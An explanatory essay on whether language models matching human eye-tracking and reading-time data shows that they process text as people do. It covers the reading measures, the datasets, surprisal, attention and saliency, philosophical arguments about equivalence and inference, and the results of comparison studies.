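# Does matching human reading behaviour show that a model processes text like a human?

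## How reading is measured in people and in language models

When people read, their eyes move across the text in short jumps and rest longer on some words than on others. Psychologists record these movements, or time readers in other ways, to study how people understand language. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict words, also gives the words of a sentence unequal weight in its calculations. Researchers compare the two, and many take agreement as a sign that the model processes text the way a person does. Whether they are right depends first on what researchers measure in each.

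People can read the same sentence quite differently, so studies usually compare a model with an average over readers. *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing* (Hollenstein and Beinborn, 2021) plots how two people read "The soundtrack alone is worth the price of admission", a sentence from ZuCo, a collection of eye-tracking recordings. One read to the end and then jumped back to "alone". The other jumped back several times, apparently to make sense of the second half. Hollenstein and Beinborn calculated what share of a reader's time on the sentence went to each word, which cancels the difference between fast and slow readers. They then averaged these shares over all readers, which gives a pattern that may not describe any single person.

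### Fixations, skips and regressions

When people read, their eyes pause on one spot of the text (a fixation), then jump quickly to another (a saccade), taking in almost nothing during the jump. According to *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*, fixations in reading tend to last 225 to 250 milliseconds, and an average saccade covers seven to nine letters. Readers fixate about 70% of the words and skip the rest. About 10 to 15% of eye movements are regressions, or jumps back to earlier text.

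Skipping is hard to interpret. Small grammatical words account for much of it. Just, Carpenter and Woolley found in *Paradigms and Processes in Reading Comprehension* (1982) that college students reading science passages fixated 83% of the content words but only 39% of function words such as "the" and "of". The eye picks up useful letter information from about 18 to 20 character spaces around the point of fixation, mostly ahead of that point, so a reader may have identified a short word before reaching it. *Feedback beyond accuracy* also lists probable words among those readers tend to skip. But if the result in the title of *Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading* holds, a skip is weak evidence of how easy the word was, and a reading time of zero should not be treated as simply the low end of the scale.

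When a reader fixates a word, researchers can count the time in several ways. PolyU's *using eye tracking to study how people read* gives the example of a reader who looked at the word "cabinets" five times. Suppose someone reading the soundtrack sentence looks at "worth" for 220 milliseconds, shifts slightly within the word and looks for another 90, jumps back to "alone" for 180, returns to "worth" for 150, and then moves on to "price".

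- First fixation duration is the length of the first pause on the word: 220 milliseconds.
- Gaze duration adds up all pauses on the word before the eye leaves it for the first time: 220 + 90 = 310.
- Total reading time adds up every pause on the word, including later visits: 310 + 150 = 460.
- Go-past time runs from the first pause on the word until the eye moves beyond it to the right, and so includes the pause on "alone": 310 + 180 + 150 = 640.

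*Oculomotor Behavior of L2 Readers with Typologically Distant L1 Background* follows the usual division of eye-movement measures into early and late. First fixation duration and gaze duration are early measures, which researchers associate mainly with recognising a word and retrieving its meaning. Total reading time and go-past time are late measures, which also reflect fitting the word into the sentence. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat a regression, or backward eye movement, as a likely sign of difficulty with this fitting. They analyse forward and backward exits from a word separately, because averaging over both hides much of the difference. A claim that a model "predicts reading times" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

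All of this assumes that time on a word reflects mental work on that word, which is true only loosely for single words. In *Real Reading Behavior*, Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter (1980) built a computer model of reading on a strong form of the assumption, in which the eye moves on only once the current word is fully processed. Their group's data supported this, since the length and frequency of one word explained only 0.4% of the variance in gaze duration on the next word, whereas the next word's own length and frequency explained 23.8%. Kliegl, Olson and Davidson (1982), in *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes*, objected to the statistics behind the theory, and researchers today generally expect some delay. Difficulty with a word often shows up on the word after it, an effect known as spillover, so Timkey and colleagues measure that next word separately.

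### Pressing a button for each word

Self-paced reading measures reading times without an eye-tracker. In the version that Just and colleagues introduced, the text starts as rows of dashes. Each button press uncovers the next word and covers the previous one again, and the computer records the time between presses. The reader cannot skip words or go back, so each word has exactly one reading time.

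To test how closely reading with a button resembles ordinary reading, Just and colleagues had ten students read science passages with the button and compared their times with earlier eye-tracking data for the same passages. Across words, average button times correlated with average gaze durations at .57, a reasonable correlation but far too low to treat the two measures as interchangeable. Reading with a button was also much slower, at about 462 milliseconds per word against 239. Part of the difference arises because the eye-tracking average counts skipped words as zero; for words that readers fixated, the average was 327. The button roughly halved the effects of word length and frequency but magnified most others three or four times. For example, students using the button paused an extra 403 milliseconds at the end of a sentence.

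The method is cheap and can be run online, which is why some large datasets use it. Its weakness, as Timkey and colleagues point out, is that it combines several stages of processing into one measurement.

### Length, frequency and predictability

Three properties of a word have well-established effects on how long people spend on it.

Length is the simplest factor, since longer words take longer to read. In the button experiment, each extra character added about 15 milliseconds. Frequency is how often a word occurs in the language, and people read common words faster. *Feedback beyond accuracy* attributes as much as 30 to 90 milliseconds of fixation time per word to frequency. Predictability is how likely a word is given the words before it, and people read expected words faster. Futrell, Gibson and colleagues (2017), in *The Natural Stories Corpus*, checked all three factors on self-paced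 reading times from 181 people. They measured predictability as a word's probability given the two preceding words, and each factor had the expected effect.

Of the three, only predictability is difficult to measure. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, give the example "I purchased a ...", which is more likely to continue with "banana" than "cassowary". In the traditional method, the cloze task, people continue the sentence and researchers count their answers. This works for likely words, but comparing two unlikely words would require answers from many millions of people. Counting word sequences in a large body of text avoids this problem, but the counts cover only the last one to four words of context. Neural language models use far more context and can assign a probability to any word, so cognitive scientists quickly adopted them.

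Word length, frequency and predictability are also correlated. "The" and "of", for example, are short, extremely common and usually easy to guess. A measure that tracks one of these properties will tend to track the others, and will match human reading times to some degree whatever mechanism produces it. Studies of predictability therefore account for length and frequency first, then measure how much a model's probabilities improve the prediction of reading times (the reading-time fit).

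### From a sentence to a probability

Almost all the models in these comparisons are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer that predicts the next word works roughly like this:

1. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each. The vector is the token's first representation.
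2. It updates each token's representation with information from other tokens. An attention head, one of many parallel units, gives every available token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes a weighted average of what those tokens contribute.
3. It transforms each updated vector separately. Steps 2 and 3 together form a layer, and the model passes the text through many layers, each starting from the output of the one before.
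4. From the final vector of the last token it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and rescales the scores so that they are all positive and sum to 1. These are the next-token probabilities.

Models differ in which tokens they can use in step 2. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis (2025), in *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models*, distinguish models like GPT, which work from left to right, from models like BERT, which use the context on both sides. BERT is trained to fill in a hidden word, which seems less like reading because people meet words in order. Hollenstein and Beinborn argue in reply that readers regress to earlier words, and by then already know what follows them. This argument is fair for total reading time, which includes those second looks, but weaker for first fixations.

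### Attention weights, saliency and surprisal

Researchers take three quantities from such a model and set them beside reading data.

An attention weight is the share that one token's representation receives in the average a head uses to update another's, as in step 2. If a head updating "worth" gives "soundtrack" a weight of .6, 60% of the average comes from "soundtrack". The standard small version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so one sentence yields 144 sets of weights, and the researcher must choose among them or combine them. Hollenstein and Beinborn used the last layer.

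Saliency is a score for how strongly a small change in an input word would change the model's output. It is the size of the gradient, which is the rate at which the output score changes as the word's vector changes. With BERT, Hollenstein and Beinborn hid each word of a sentence in turn, computed every word's saliency for recovering the hidden one, and added up the scores to get one total per word.

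Surprisal comes from the output alone, and needs no view of the model's interior. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. With base 2 the unit is the bit:

surprisal = −log₂(probability)

Each halving of a word's probability adds one bit of surprisal. A word with probability 1 therefore has a surprisal of 0 bits, a word with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. When a model splits a word into tokens, the word's surprisal is the sum of the tokens' surprisals. If the first of two tokens has probability 1/2 and the second has probability 1/4 given the first, the word's surprisal is 1 + 2 = 3 bits, the same as for a single token with probability 1/8.

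Attention and saliency measure how much a word contributes to the processing of a text, while surprisal measures how unexpected the word is. A model could resemble readers on one of these measures but not on the others.

### The datasets

A few public collections supply most of the human data. The table draws on the survey by Jakobi, Reich and colleagues (2026) in *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading*, work by Futrell and colleagues, and the dataset comparison in LaCC Lab's *OneStop*.

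| Dataset | Readers | Texts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZuCo | 30 | Single English sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia | Eye-tracking, with brain activity recorded from the scalp |
| GECO | 33, including 14 native English speakers | A whole Agatha Christie novel, in English and Dutch | Eye-tracking |
| Dundee | 20, of whom 10 read English | Newspaper texts in English and French; about 51,500 English words | Eye-tracking |
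| Natural Stories | 181 | 10 edited English stories and articles; 10,245 words | Self-paced reading |
| Provo | 84 | 55 short English passages; 2,689 words | Eye-tracking |
| MECO | 1,189 | 12 encyclopedic texts, in 22 languages | Eye-tracking |
| OneStop | 360 | 30 *Guardian* articles, in original and simplified versions | Eye-tracking |

GECO and Dundee have many words from few readers, while Provo has few words from many readers. For Natural Stories, Futrell and colleagues rewrote existing texts to include many of the constructions on which theories of reading disagree, while keeping the texts fluent. They reasoned that these constructions are rare in ordinary prose because it is written to be easy to read. OneStop varies the purpose of reading by showing half of its participants the comprehension question before the paragraph, so that they read to find the answer.

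The measures in these collections depend on choices researchers made when processing the raw data. An eye-tracker records screen coordinates many times a second, and software has to group them into fixations and assign the fixations to words. Jakobi and colleagues warn that changing the minimum length of a fixation from 50 to 150 milliseconds changes the word-level measures. Futrell and colleagues discarded times between button presses that were below 100 or above 3,000 milliseconds. They also discarded a participant's data for a story if the participant answered fewer than five of the six questions about it correctly.

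### What a rank correlation says

Attention weights and milliseconds have no common unit, so many studies compare only the order of the words. Spearman's rank correlation does this. It is 1 when two orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose readers spend most time on "soundtrack", then "admission", "price", "worth" and "alone":

| Rank correlation with readers | Order of the words by the model's scores, highest first |
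|---|---|
| 1 | soundtrack, admission, price, worth, alone |
| .5 | price, admission, soundtrack, alone, worth |
| 0 | worth, soundtrack, price, alone, admission |

At .5, the model ranks the right three words highest but puts the wrong one first. With only five words, that can easily be luck, because 27 of the 120 possible orders reach .5 or more. Researchers therefore average over hundreds or thousands of sentences. When Hollenstein and Beinborn randomly shuffled the models' scores as a check, the average was 0.

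Ranks don't show the size of the differences between words. A model that put nearly all its weight on "soundtrack" could still score a perfect 1 against readers who spread their time almost evenly. Hollenstein and Beinborn saw a mild version of this in individual sentences, where the model's saliency varied more sharply from word to word than human fixation times did.

A high correlation with human reading should also be compared with a simple baseline. Within sentences, the number of letters in a word alone had a rank correlation with people's relative fixation time of .69 in GECO and .75 in ZuCo, so a method that only counted letters would appear to agree strongly with human readers. These correlations also depend on the method of averaging. They fell to .31 and .47 when Hollenstein and Beinborn adjusted for sentence length and then pooled the words of all sentences.

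## What it would mean for a model to process text as people do

A program that only counts letters agrees fairly well with readers about which words take longest, and it obviously cannot read. Agreement on reading times is therefore not the same thing as processing text the way a person does. That phrase can stand for any of four claims:

- Same outputs: given the same text, the model and the person respond alike, for example by guessing the same next word.
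- Same pattern of difficulty: the words that slow people down are also the words with high values on some model quantity, such as surprisal.
- Same procedure: both go through the same steps, with the same kinds of intermediate results.
- Same physical mechanism: the steps run on the same kind of hardware.

The claim that a language model processes text as people do is about its procedure, not its hardware, since language models run on computer chips. The dispute is over whether having difficulty with the same parts of a text is evidence that the model and people use the same procedure.

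The neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) set out the usual way to separate such claims. His computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry them out. Outputs belong to the first level, procedure to the second and hardware to the third. The pattern of difficulty is an observation that researchers use as evidence about the levels, so it has no level of its own.

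Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), divides the levels a little differently, into a physical level, a level of symbols and a level of knowledge. In his example, a calculator's faint printing has an electrical or mechanical explanation. But if the calculator takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, yet adds large and small numbers equally fast, the explanation has to describe its method.

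Pylyshyn developed the distinction between weak and strong equivalence in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his book *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. The basic operations matter because they change how a process behaves. A machine that can jump straight to a stored item needs about as many steps to look up a name in a long table as in a short one. A machine that can only move along a tape can imitate the same program, but the number of steps it needs grows with the square of the number of entries.

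By this standard, nobody can yet show that a model is strongly equivalent to a reader, because nobody knows the basic operations of human reading. Researchers can still study one feature of the procedure, such as whether a system settles on one interpretation of an ambiguous sentence and revises it later.

### A table, a letter counter and two sorting programs

A program could store the average reading time of every word in Natural Stories and print the times on request. It would match the human data perfectly, but only because it had copied them. Pylyshyn writes that a system that merely outputs a response and a time does not explain the process, "no matter how well these outputs fit the observed data".

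Testing models on new text rules out the table, which fails as soon as the text changes, but not the letter counter, which works on any English sentence because long words take longer to read everywhere. A program that succeeds on new text has not memorised the answers, but it may still have no information about what the words mean.

Timing is more informative about sorting programs. Insertion sort takes the items of a list one by one and moves each back past any larger items before it. Merge sort starts from single items and repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones. Both return the same sorted list, so they are weakly equivalent. The table shows how many times each program compares two items.

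| List | Insertion sort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| 8 items, already in order | 7 | 12 |
| 8 items, in reverse order | 28 | 12 |
| 16 items, already in order | 15 | 32 |
| 16 items, in reverse order | 120 | 32 |

Someone who could see only the running times could tell insertion sort from merge sort by reversing the list. This multiplies insertion sort's work by four for 8 items and by eight for 16, but doesn't change merge sort's.

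A correlation can easily fail to show this. Suppose the experimenter times only shuffled lists of 10, 100 and 1,000 items. Both programs take longer on longer lists, so their average times have a rank correlation of 1. Greater list length, like greater word length in reading, makes almost any procedure take longer. The experimenter learns about the procedure only by changing something that affects one program and not the other.

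### Why timing can be evidence of procedure

Pylyshyn argued that psychologists can find evidence of which procedure people use by putting different kinds of behaviour to different uses. He was answering an objection, widely supported among psychologists, that no experiment could reveal the procedure because they can observe only behaviour and weakly equivalent systems behave alike. On his account, a model has to produce the same answer as a person, and the time the person took is a clue to how they produced it. A model accounts for the time only if it needs more steps on the inputs where people slow down. The relevant measure is how the number of steps changes with the input, since the total depends on the machine and means little.

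This is the best argument for using reading times, but it also assumes that more time means more steps. Pylyshyn gives cases where that is false. A computer may take longer because the arm of its disk drive has farther to travel, which has nothing to do with the program. People asked to imagine folding a sheet of paper may take as long as they believe real folding takes, regardless of the mental steps involved. He therefore wants independent support for the assumption, for example from several methods that point to the same steps. Reading research provides some of this support. In both eye-tracking and button-press studies, the same properties of a word slow people down, though by different amounts.

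*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues for a stricter condition, that processing times can help us choose between computational models only if each type of state in the models corresponds to a type of brain state. It concludes that psychologists need to study the brain as well as the procedure. Pylyshyn agrees that a mental operation has no duration by definition. He considers it an empirical question whether a basic operation always takes the brain about the same time, and he thinks consistent results are reason enough to proceed as if it does.

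Even on his account, a match in how the number of steps varies is necessary for strong equivalence, but not sufficient. A model that matches people in this way may therefore still use a different procedure, although a clear mismatch would show that it does.

### A transformer does not slow down

Pylyshyn's argument is hard to apply to a transformer, because a transformer passes every token through the same layers and does about the same amount of computation for each. In the soundtrack sentence, "of" takes as much arithmetic as "price". Attention takes more computation when there are more earlier tokens, but that depends on the word's position, not its difficulty. The main exception is that the model may split a rare word into, say, three tokens, which takes about three times the computation of a common word. When a researcher runs a finished text through a model to get surprisal values,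 the model usually processes all the tokens at once.

The model has no reading times of its own, so researchers need a linking assumption, a rule that converts some quantity in the model into time. For surprisal, the rule comes from surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008. In the version given in *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026), a word's difficulty is proportional to its surprisal, so every bit adds the same amount of time. If each bit added 4 milliseconds, a word with a surprisal of 3 bits would take 12 milliseconds longer to read than a word the reader was certain of. Researchers estimate the milliseconds per bit from the human data, and nothing in the model corresponds to that number.

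Surprisal theory holds that a person's effort in reading a word depends on how probable the word was, and researchers use a model to estimate that probability. Wilcox, in *Going Beyond "Humanlike"*, can therefore test the theory with neural networks while holding that they process language "extremely differently from people". One difference Wilcox lists is that people rely on fallible memory, while a model has perfect memory over a limited context. If the theory is right, any system with the right probabilities will predict reading times, however it computes them. A good fit therefore supports the theory and the probabilities, but it is weak evidence about the model's procedure.

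Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared small language models' predictions with people's completions of about 3,000 sentences. Two of the models, GPT-2 and Pythia, produced final probabilities that correlated at .92. The researchers then extracted a provisional prediction from every layer. In GPT-2 the probabilities of people's completions changed sharply just before the end, while in Pythia they rose gradually from layer to layer. This difference can't be seen in the final probabilities alone. The researchers think it is most likely due to how Pythia encodes words, so the two models' processing steps may differ less than the layer-by-layer predictions suggest.

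Comparing attention weights or saliency with human reading also requires a linking assumption, namely that people look longer at words that contribute more to their understanding of the sentence. That is plausible, but people also look longer at words because they are long or unfamiliar.

### Reasoning models do vary their effort

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, come closer to what Pylyshyn had in mind, because they produce more tokens for some problems than for others and each token takes computation. De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that the length of this written reasoning predicts how long people take on the same problems. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that across seven tasks this correlation averaged .57 within a task and reached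 .97 between the task averages, though the second figure rests on only seven points. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, found a similar link in three leading models making content moderation decisions.

Hu and Wang's own experiment comes closer to reversing the list. They varied arithmetic problems in four ways, such as adding a digit or requiring a carry, and counted the tokens two open-weight OpenAI models wrote. The models almost always reasoned for longer on the harder version, which also takes people longer. Carrying reliably slowed people when the problem was in numerals but not when it was in words, and the larger model showed roughly the same pattern. This is better evidence than a correlation over mixed problems, but carrying adds a step to almost any method of written arithmetic, and the models learned from text in which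 people work through sums.

The same problems can be hard for people and models, yet the two can respond to the difficulty differently. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data on visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out an abstract rule. Models tended to reason longer on the puzzles that took people longer, with rank correlations of .16 to .30. But on any given puzzle, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. People seem to give up early on some puzzles they cannot solve, where models keep writing. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the model result compares different models. The contrast was also less clear in a relational reasoning task, where separate analyses found that successful attempts were longer for both people and models.

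The length of a model's reasoning is also a doubtful measure of how many steps it takes. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a case in which DeepSeek-R1 used far more tokens to square a number than to work out a sum and then square it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI reasoning right for the wrong reasons?* (2026), researchers could cut half of a model's reasoning and barely hurt its performance.

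Critics of de Varda and colleagues objected, among other things, that similar behaviour does not justify conclusions about a shared mechanism. In their replies, as Hu and Wang summarise them, de Varda and colleagues placed the match between people and models at the "rational rather than algorithmic level". In other words, people and models both spend more effort where a problem demands more, but may do so by different means.

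A reasoning model varies its effort when solving a problem, after reading it. While reading, it does the same fixed computation per token as any other transformer, so its flexible effort does not provide a counterpart to human reading times.

### The argument in five premises

Many researchers move from agreement to likeness in one step. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition for models trained on about as much language as a child hears, treat a higher correlation with readers as the mark of a more human-like model. Spelled out, the argument needs several premises:

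1. The model quantity reflects how the model reaches its output.
2. The agreement is greater than word length and frequency alone would produce.
3. The human measure reflects comprehension, and not only word recognition and the control of the eyes.
4. A system that worked differently would be unlikely to agree with readers as well.
5. Agreement on ordinary text carries over to unusual text and to judgments.

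From the first four premises, someone can argue that the model and human readers share a procedure, or at least an important part of one. Premise 5 is needed only for predictions about behaviour, and it could be true without the others. If models that fit reading data better also behaved more like people in other ways, the fit would be useful whatever procedure the models used.

The letter counter fails premise 2, and the table of reading times fails premise 5. The sorting programs on shuffled lists show what goes wrong without premise 4. Premise 3 is less obvious. Someone who sounds out a text in a language they don't know will spend longer on the longer words and understand none of them, so reading times can look quite normal without comprehension.

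Premise 1 means something different for each model quantity. Surprisal is computed from the model's output, so it cannot by itself show how the model produced that output. Attention weights come from inside the model, but they can look sensible to people without reflecting what the model relied on. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) similarly found that switching off the attention heads that most resembled human brain recordings hurt the models' performance much less than switching off heads selected for their effect on the answer.

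### Does the argument affirm the consequent?

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to the form of such arguments. Their objection covers comparisons of neural networks with brains and behaviour in general, and it applies directly to reading. Researchers assume that if a model does what people do, it should correlate with human data. They then observe the correlation and conclude that the model does what people do. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which infers "A" from "if A then B" and "B".

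Their example is two mantelpiece clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a chip. Anyone can read the time from either clock, but they can't learn about the gears in the first by opening the second. Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

Guest and Martin also point to a double standard, in which researchers treat a model's successes as evidence that it is like people but give little weight to its failures. If correlation implied likeness, a model that clearly differed from people could not correlate with them. Image classifiers sometimes make errors no person would make, such as labelling an obvious panda a gibbon after someone has changed the pixels imperceptibly. Researchers who see this usually say that the model needs different training or an extra component, and rarely conclude that it is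 unlike people.

Defenders of the argument can reply that it is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. On this view, the model matches readers, a shared procedure would explain the match, and no other explanation is as good. Guest and Martin recommend this kind of inference, but they note that it has the same logical form as the fallacy and works only when there are good explanations to choose from.

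The reply is partly right, since most evidence in science has this form and it would be odd to reject all of it. But the argument then depends on how plausible the rival explanations are, and for reading there are strong ones. Long and rare words take people longer to read and also tend to have high surprisal. Models also learn from text that people wrote, so they pick up many of the same expectations about what comes next. Either could make a model's results agree substantially with human reading behaviour even if the model and people don't use the same procedure.

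### How much a match should change one's mind

Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Suppose someone starts out 20% confident that a model shares the relevant procedure with readers, which may be generous given how differently the two are built. Suppose also that a model with the same procedure would match the reading data with probability .9. Everything then depends on how often a model with a different procedure would match. If that probability is .8, the confidence after a match is

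(.2 × .9) / (.2 × .9 + .8 × .8) = .18 / .82 ≈ 22%

If it is only .1, the same calculation gives .18 / .26, or about 69%. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the result depends on premise 4.

| Chance of a match with the same procedure | Chance of a match with a different procedure | Confidence after a match | Confidence after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | .8 | 22% | 11% |
| .9 | .1 | 69% | 3% |

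The last column addresses the complaint about double standards. If passing the test can raise confidence to 69%, failing it must be able to lower confidence to 3%. A researcher who would explain away a failure should therefore not raise their confidence all the way to 69% after a success.

Repeating a weak test helps less than it seems to. Ten weak matches would raise confidence from 20% to about 45% if they were independent, but they usually aren't, because word length, word frequency and shared text affect results in all the datasets. A single test that held those factors constant, and in which rival procedures led to different reading times, would be more informative than all ten.

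## Do models attend to the words that people look at longest?

Within a sentence, word length alone has a rank correlation of about .7 with the time people spend on each word. Premise 2 therefore requires a model to agree with readers in ways that length and frequency do not explain. To test this, researchers usually score how important each word in a sentence is to the model, and compare the scores with reading times. Their results range from almost no agreement to very strong agreement, and much of that variation comes from differences in how they compute and compare the scores.

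### Scoring a word

The simplest score is the average attention a word receives. Each head has a grid of attention weights, with a row for every word it updates and a column for every word it draws on. Researchers average the grids of all the heads in a layer, then average each column. Many studies do this for the last layer.

By the last layer, however, the model has mixed the words together. The representation at the position of "soundtrack" contains information from the rest of the sentence, so a high weight on it doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself matters much. Attention flow is meant to correct for this by treating the model as a network of pipes. Each word has a node in every layer, and each attention weight is the capacity of a pipe between two nodes in neighbouring layers. Whatever enters a node must leave it. A word's score is the largest amount that can flow between the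 top of the network and that word at the bottom.

Take a model with two layers and a text with only the words "soundtrack" and "worth". When layer 2 updates "worth", it puts a weight of .6 on "soundtrack" and .4 on "worth". Layer 1 put .3 on "soundtrack" and .7 on "worth" when it updated "soundtrack", and .5 on each when it updated "worth". The narrower pipe on each route limits the flow from "worth" at the top to the two input words:

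| Input word | Route through "soundtrack" | Route through "worth" | Total flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| soundtrack | smaller of .6 and .3 = .3 | smaller of .4 and .5 = .4 | .7 |
| worth | smaller of .6 and .7 = .6 | smaller of .4 and .5 = .4 | 1.0 |

Last-layer attention ranks "soundtrack" first, but attention flow ranks "worth" first, because most of what layer 2 took from the "soundtrack" position had come from "worth".

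Gradient saliency does not use attention weights at all. In the version that Hollenstein and Beinborn used, Xᵢ is the sentence with word i hidden, fᵢ is the score the model gives to the correct word for the gap, and xⱼ is the vector of word j. The saliency of word j for recovering word i is

sᵢⱼ = ‖∂fᵢ(Xᵢ) / ∂xⱼ‖₂

The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each number in xⱼ. The bars around it mean the square root of the sum of the squares of those numbers, so a gradient of (3, 4) gives a saliency of 5. The total score of word j is the sum of sᵢⱼ over all the hidden words i.

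Most of these studies then compute the rank correlation between the model's scores and each word's average share of the reading time on its sentence.

### From little agreement to strong agreement

Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) reported an early, pessimistic result in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*. They recorded the gaze of 23 native English speakers who read film plots of 200 to 250 words and answered questions about them. They compared this gaze with the attention of XLNet, a transformer, and of two older kinds of neural network, LSTMs and CNNs. To do so, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. On the benchmark the questions came from, XLNet answered 91% correctly, against 84% for the LSTMs and 83% for the CNNs, but its last-layer attention was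 further from human gaze than the LSTMs' attention was.

This study's correlation of −.16 for XLNet is between the divergence of attention from gaze on each document and the number of XLNet models, out of nine, that answered its question correctly. *Eye Gaze and Self-attention* (Bensemann, Peng and colleagues, 2022) instead describes it as a correlation between XLNet's attention and gaze. The same correlation was −.73 for the LSTMs and −.72 for the CNNs, so those networks did better on documents where their attention resembled people's. XLNet answered most of the questions correctly, so its success varied little between documents, which makes any correlation hard to detect. The study does show that a model can answer well without especially human-like attention.

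Hollenstein and Beinborn then found that BERT's saliency matched reading times more closely than its last-layer attention did. Saliency correlated with reading times at .54 in GECO, the Agatha Christie novel, and .68 in ZuCo's single sentences, compared with .18 and .11 for attention. They concluded that saliency could be a more cognitively plausible way to interpret language models.

Attention matched human readers much better when researchers stopped relying on the last layer. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) computed attention flow for ZuCo sentences that 12 people had read while either judging the sentiment of film reviews or looking for a particular relation in Wikipedia sentences. They compared the transformers with the E-Z Reader, a long-established model of eye movements that combines word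 statistics with rules about how people read. The E-Z Reader matched readers better than the transformers did on the film reviews, but BERT's attention flow matched them better on the Wikipedia sentences. Mean last-layer attention had little or no correlation with reading times in either task.

Morger, Brandl and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, found much the same in English, Dutch, German and Russian. Flow, saliency and first-layer attention all correlated well with gaze, with the best correlations ranging from about .5 in Russian to .8 in German. Last-layer attention did worse. Bensemann and colleagues compared gaze with each layer of 31 versions of 11 transformers, and the first layer matched best in about two thirds of cases. Model size made no consistent difference. Models that did better on language benchmarks often matched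 gaze less well.

### Why the figures differ so much

The answer depends a good deal on the layer. In the first layer, each position still mostly represents one word, so attention to a position is close to attention to that word. In later layers, each position mixes information from several words, and some attention goes to positions that aren't words at all. *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency* (Wu, Bolliger and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that BERT puts a lot of attention on a marker that separates sentences, and that changing this attention does not affect the output.

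Results for ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, support this explanation. ALBERT uses the same parameters in every layer, and Bensemann and colleagues found that all its layers matched gaze about equally well. In Hollenstein and Beinborn's results, ALBERT's last-layer attention also matched readers better than BERT's did, at .26 in GECO and .37 in ZuCo.

How a study handles sentence length may matter just as much. Attention shares and reading shares each add up to 1 within a sentence, so both average .25 per word in a 4-word sentence and .05 per word in a 20-word sentence. If a researcher pools the words of both sentences, the two sets of shares will correlate even if the model spreads its attention evenly.

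Bensemann and colleagues pooled words in this way. In their reanalysis of Sood and colleagues' recordings, XLNet's last-layer attention correlated with gaze at .43 and .33 in the two parts of the data. When they computed shares over whole paragraphs instead of sentences, the correlations were no longer significant. The effect of sentence length is a likely reason, though they did not test this.

Averaging over readers also raises the correlations, because it removes much of the variation between individuals. Wu and colleagues found that, on film reviews, BERT's saliency had a correlation of .61 with the average reader, but an average correlation of .41 with individual readers.

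Studies using GECO show how much these choices can change the result. The table also includes *Every word counts* (Brandl and Hollenstein, 2022), which looks at individual readers. All four rows use a version of BERT and total reading times for the same English novel, although Bensemann and colleagues also included Dutch speakers reading in English.

| Study | Model score | How it was compared | Correlation |
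|---|---|---|---|
| Hollenstein and Beinborn | Last-layer attention | Within sentences, average reader | .18 |
| Brandl and Hollenstein | First-layer attention, multilingual BERT | Within sentences, individual readers | .26 |
| Hollenstein and Beinborn | Saliency | Within sentences, average reader | .54 |
| Bensemann and colleagues | First-layer attention, multilingual BERT | Words pooled across sentences, average reader | .75 |

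The two studies of multilingual BERT both averaged over the attention heads of the same layer, but one correlation is almost three times the other. Quoting only one of them could make the model look very human-like or hardly human-like.

### Reading with a question in mind

People read differently when they are looking for something. In one part of ZuCo, the question stayed on the screen while people read, and every model Bensemann and colleagues tested matched these readers less well. The correlation for the English BERT was .32, compared with .72 when the same people saw the questions only after reading.

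Training the model on the same task might be expected to restore the match. Brandl and colleagues found no such gain for attention flow after fine-tuning BERT, that is, training it further on a specific task. Wu and colleagues did find a gain in most of their models, using saliency for the task's answer:

mⱼ = ‖∂f_c / ∂xⱼ‖₁

Here f_c is the model's score for the correct label, such as "positive", and the bars mean the sum of the absolute values. Unlike Hollenstein and Beinborn's method, this one shows the model the whole sentence once, as a reader sees it. Fine-tuning raised the correlation for standard BERT from .55 to .61 on film reviews and from .51 to .53 on Wikipedia sentences.

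These two results can both be right. Fine-tuning changes what the answer depends on, which gradient-based saliency measures directly. It barely changes most attention weights before the later layers, and attention flow is limited by the smallest weights along a route, so changes elsewhere may not affect it. Fine-tuning also raised saliency's correlation with human gaze only slightly, and not in every case. For the larger BERT on film reviews, the correlation fell from .59 to .57.

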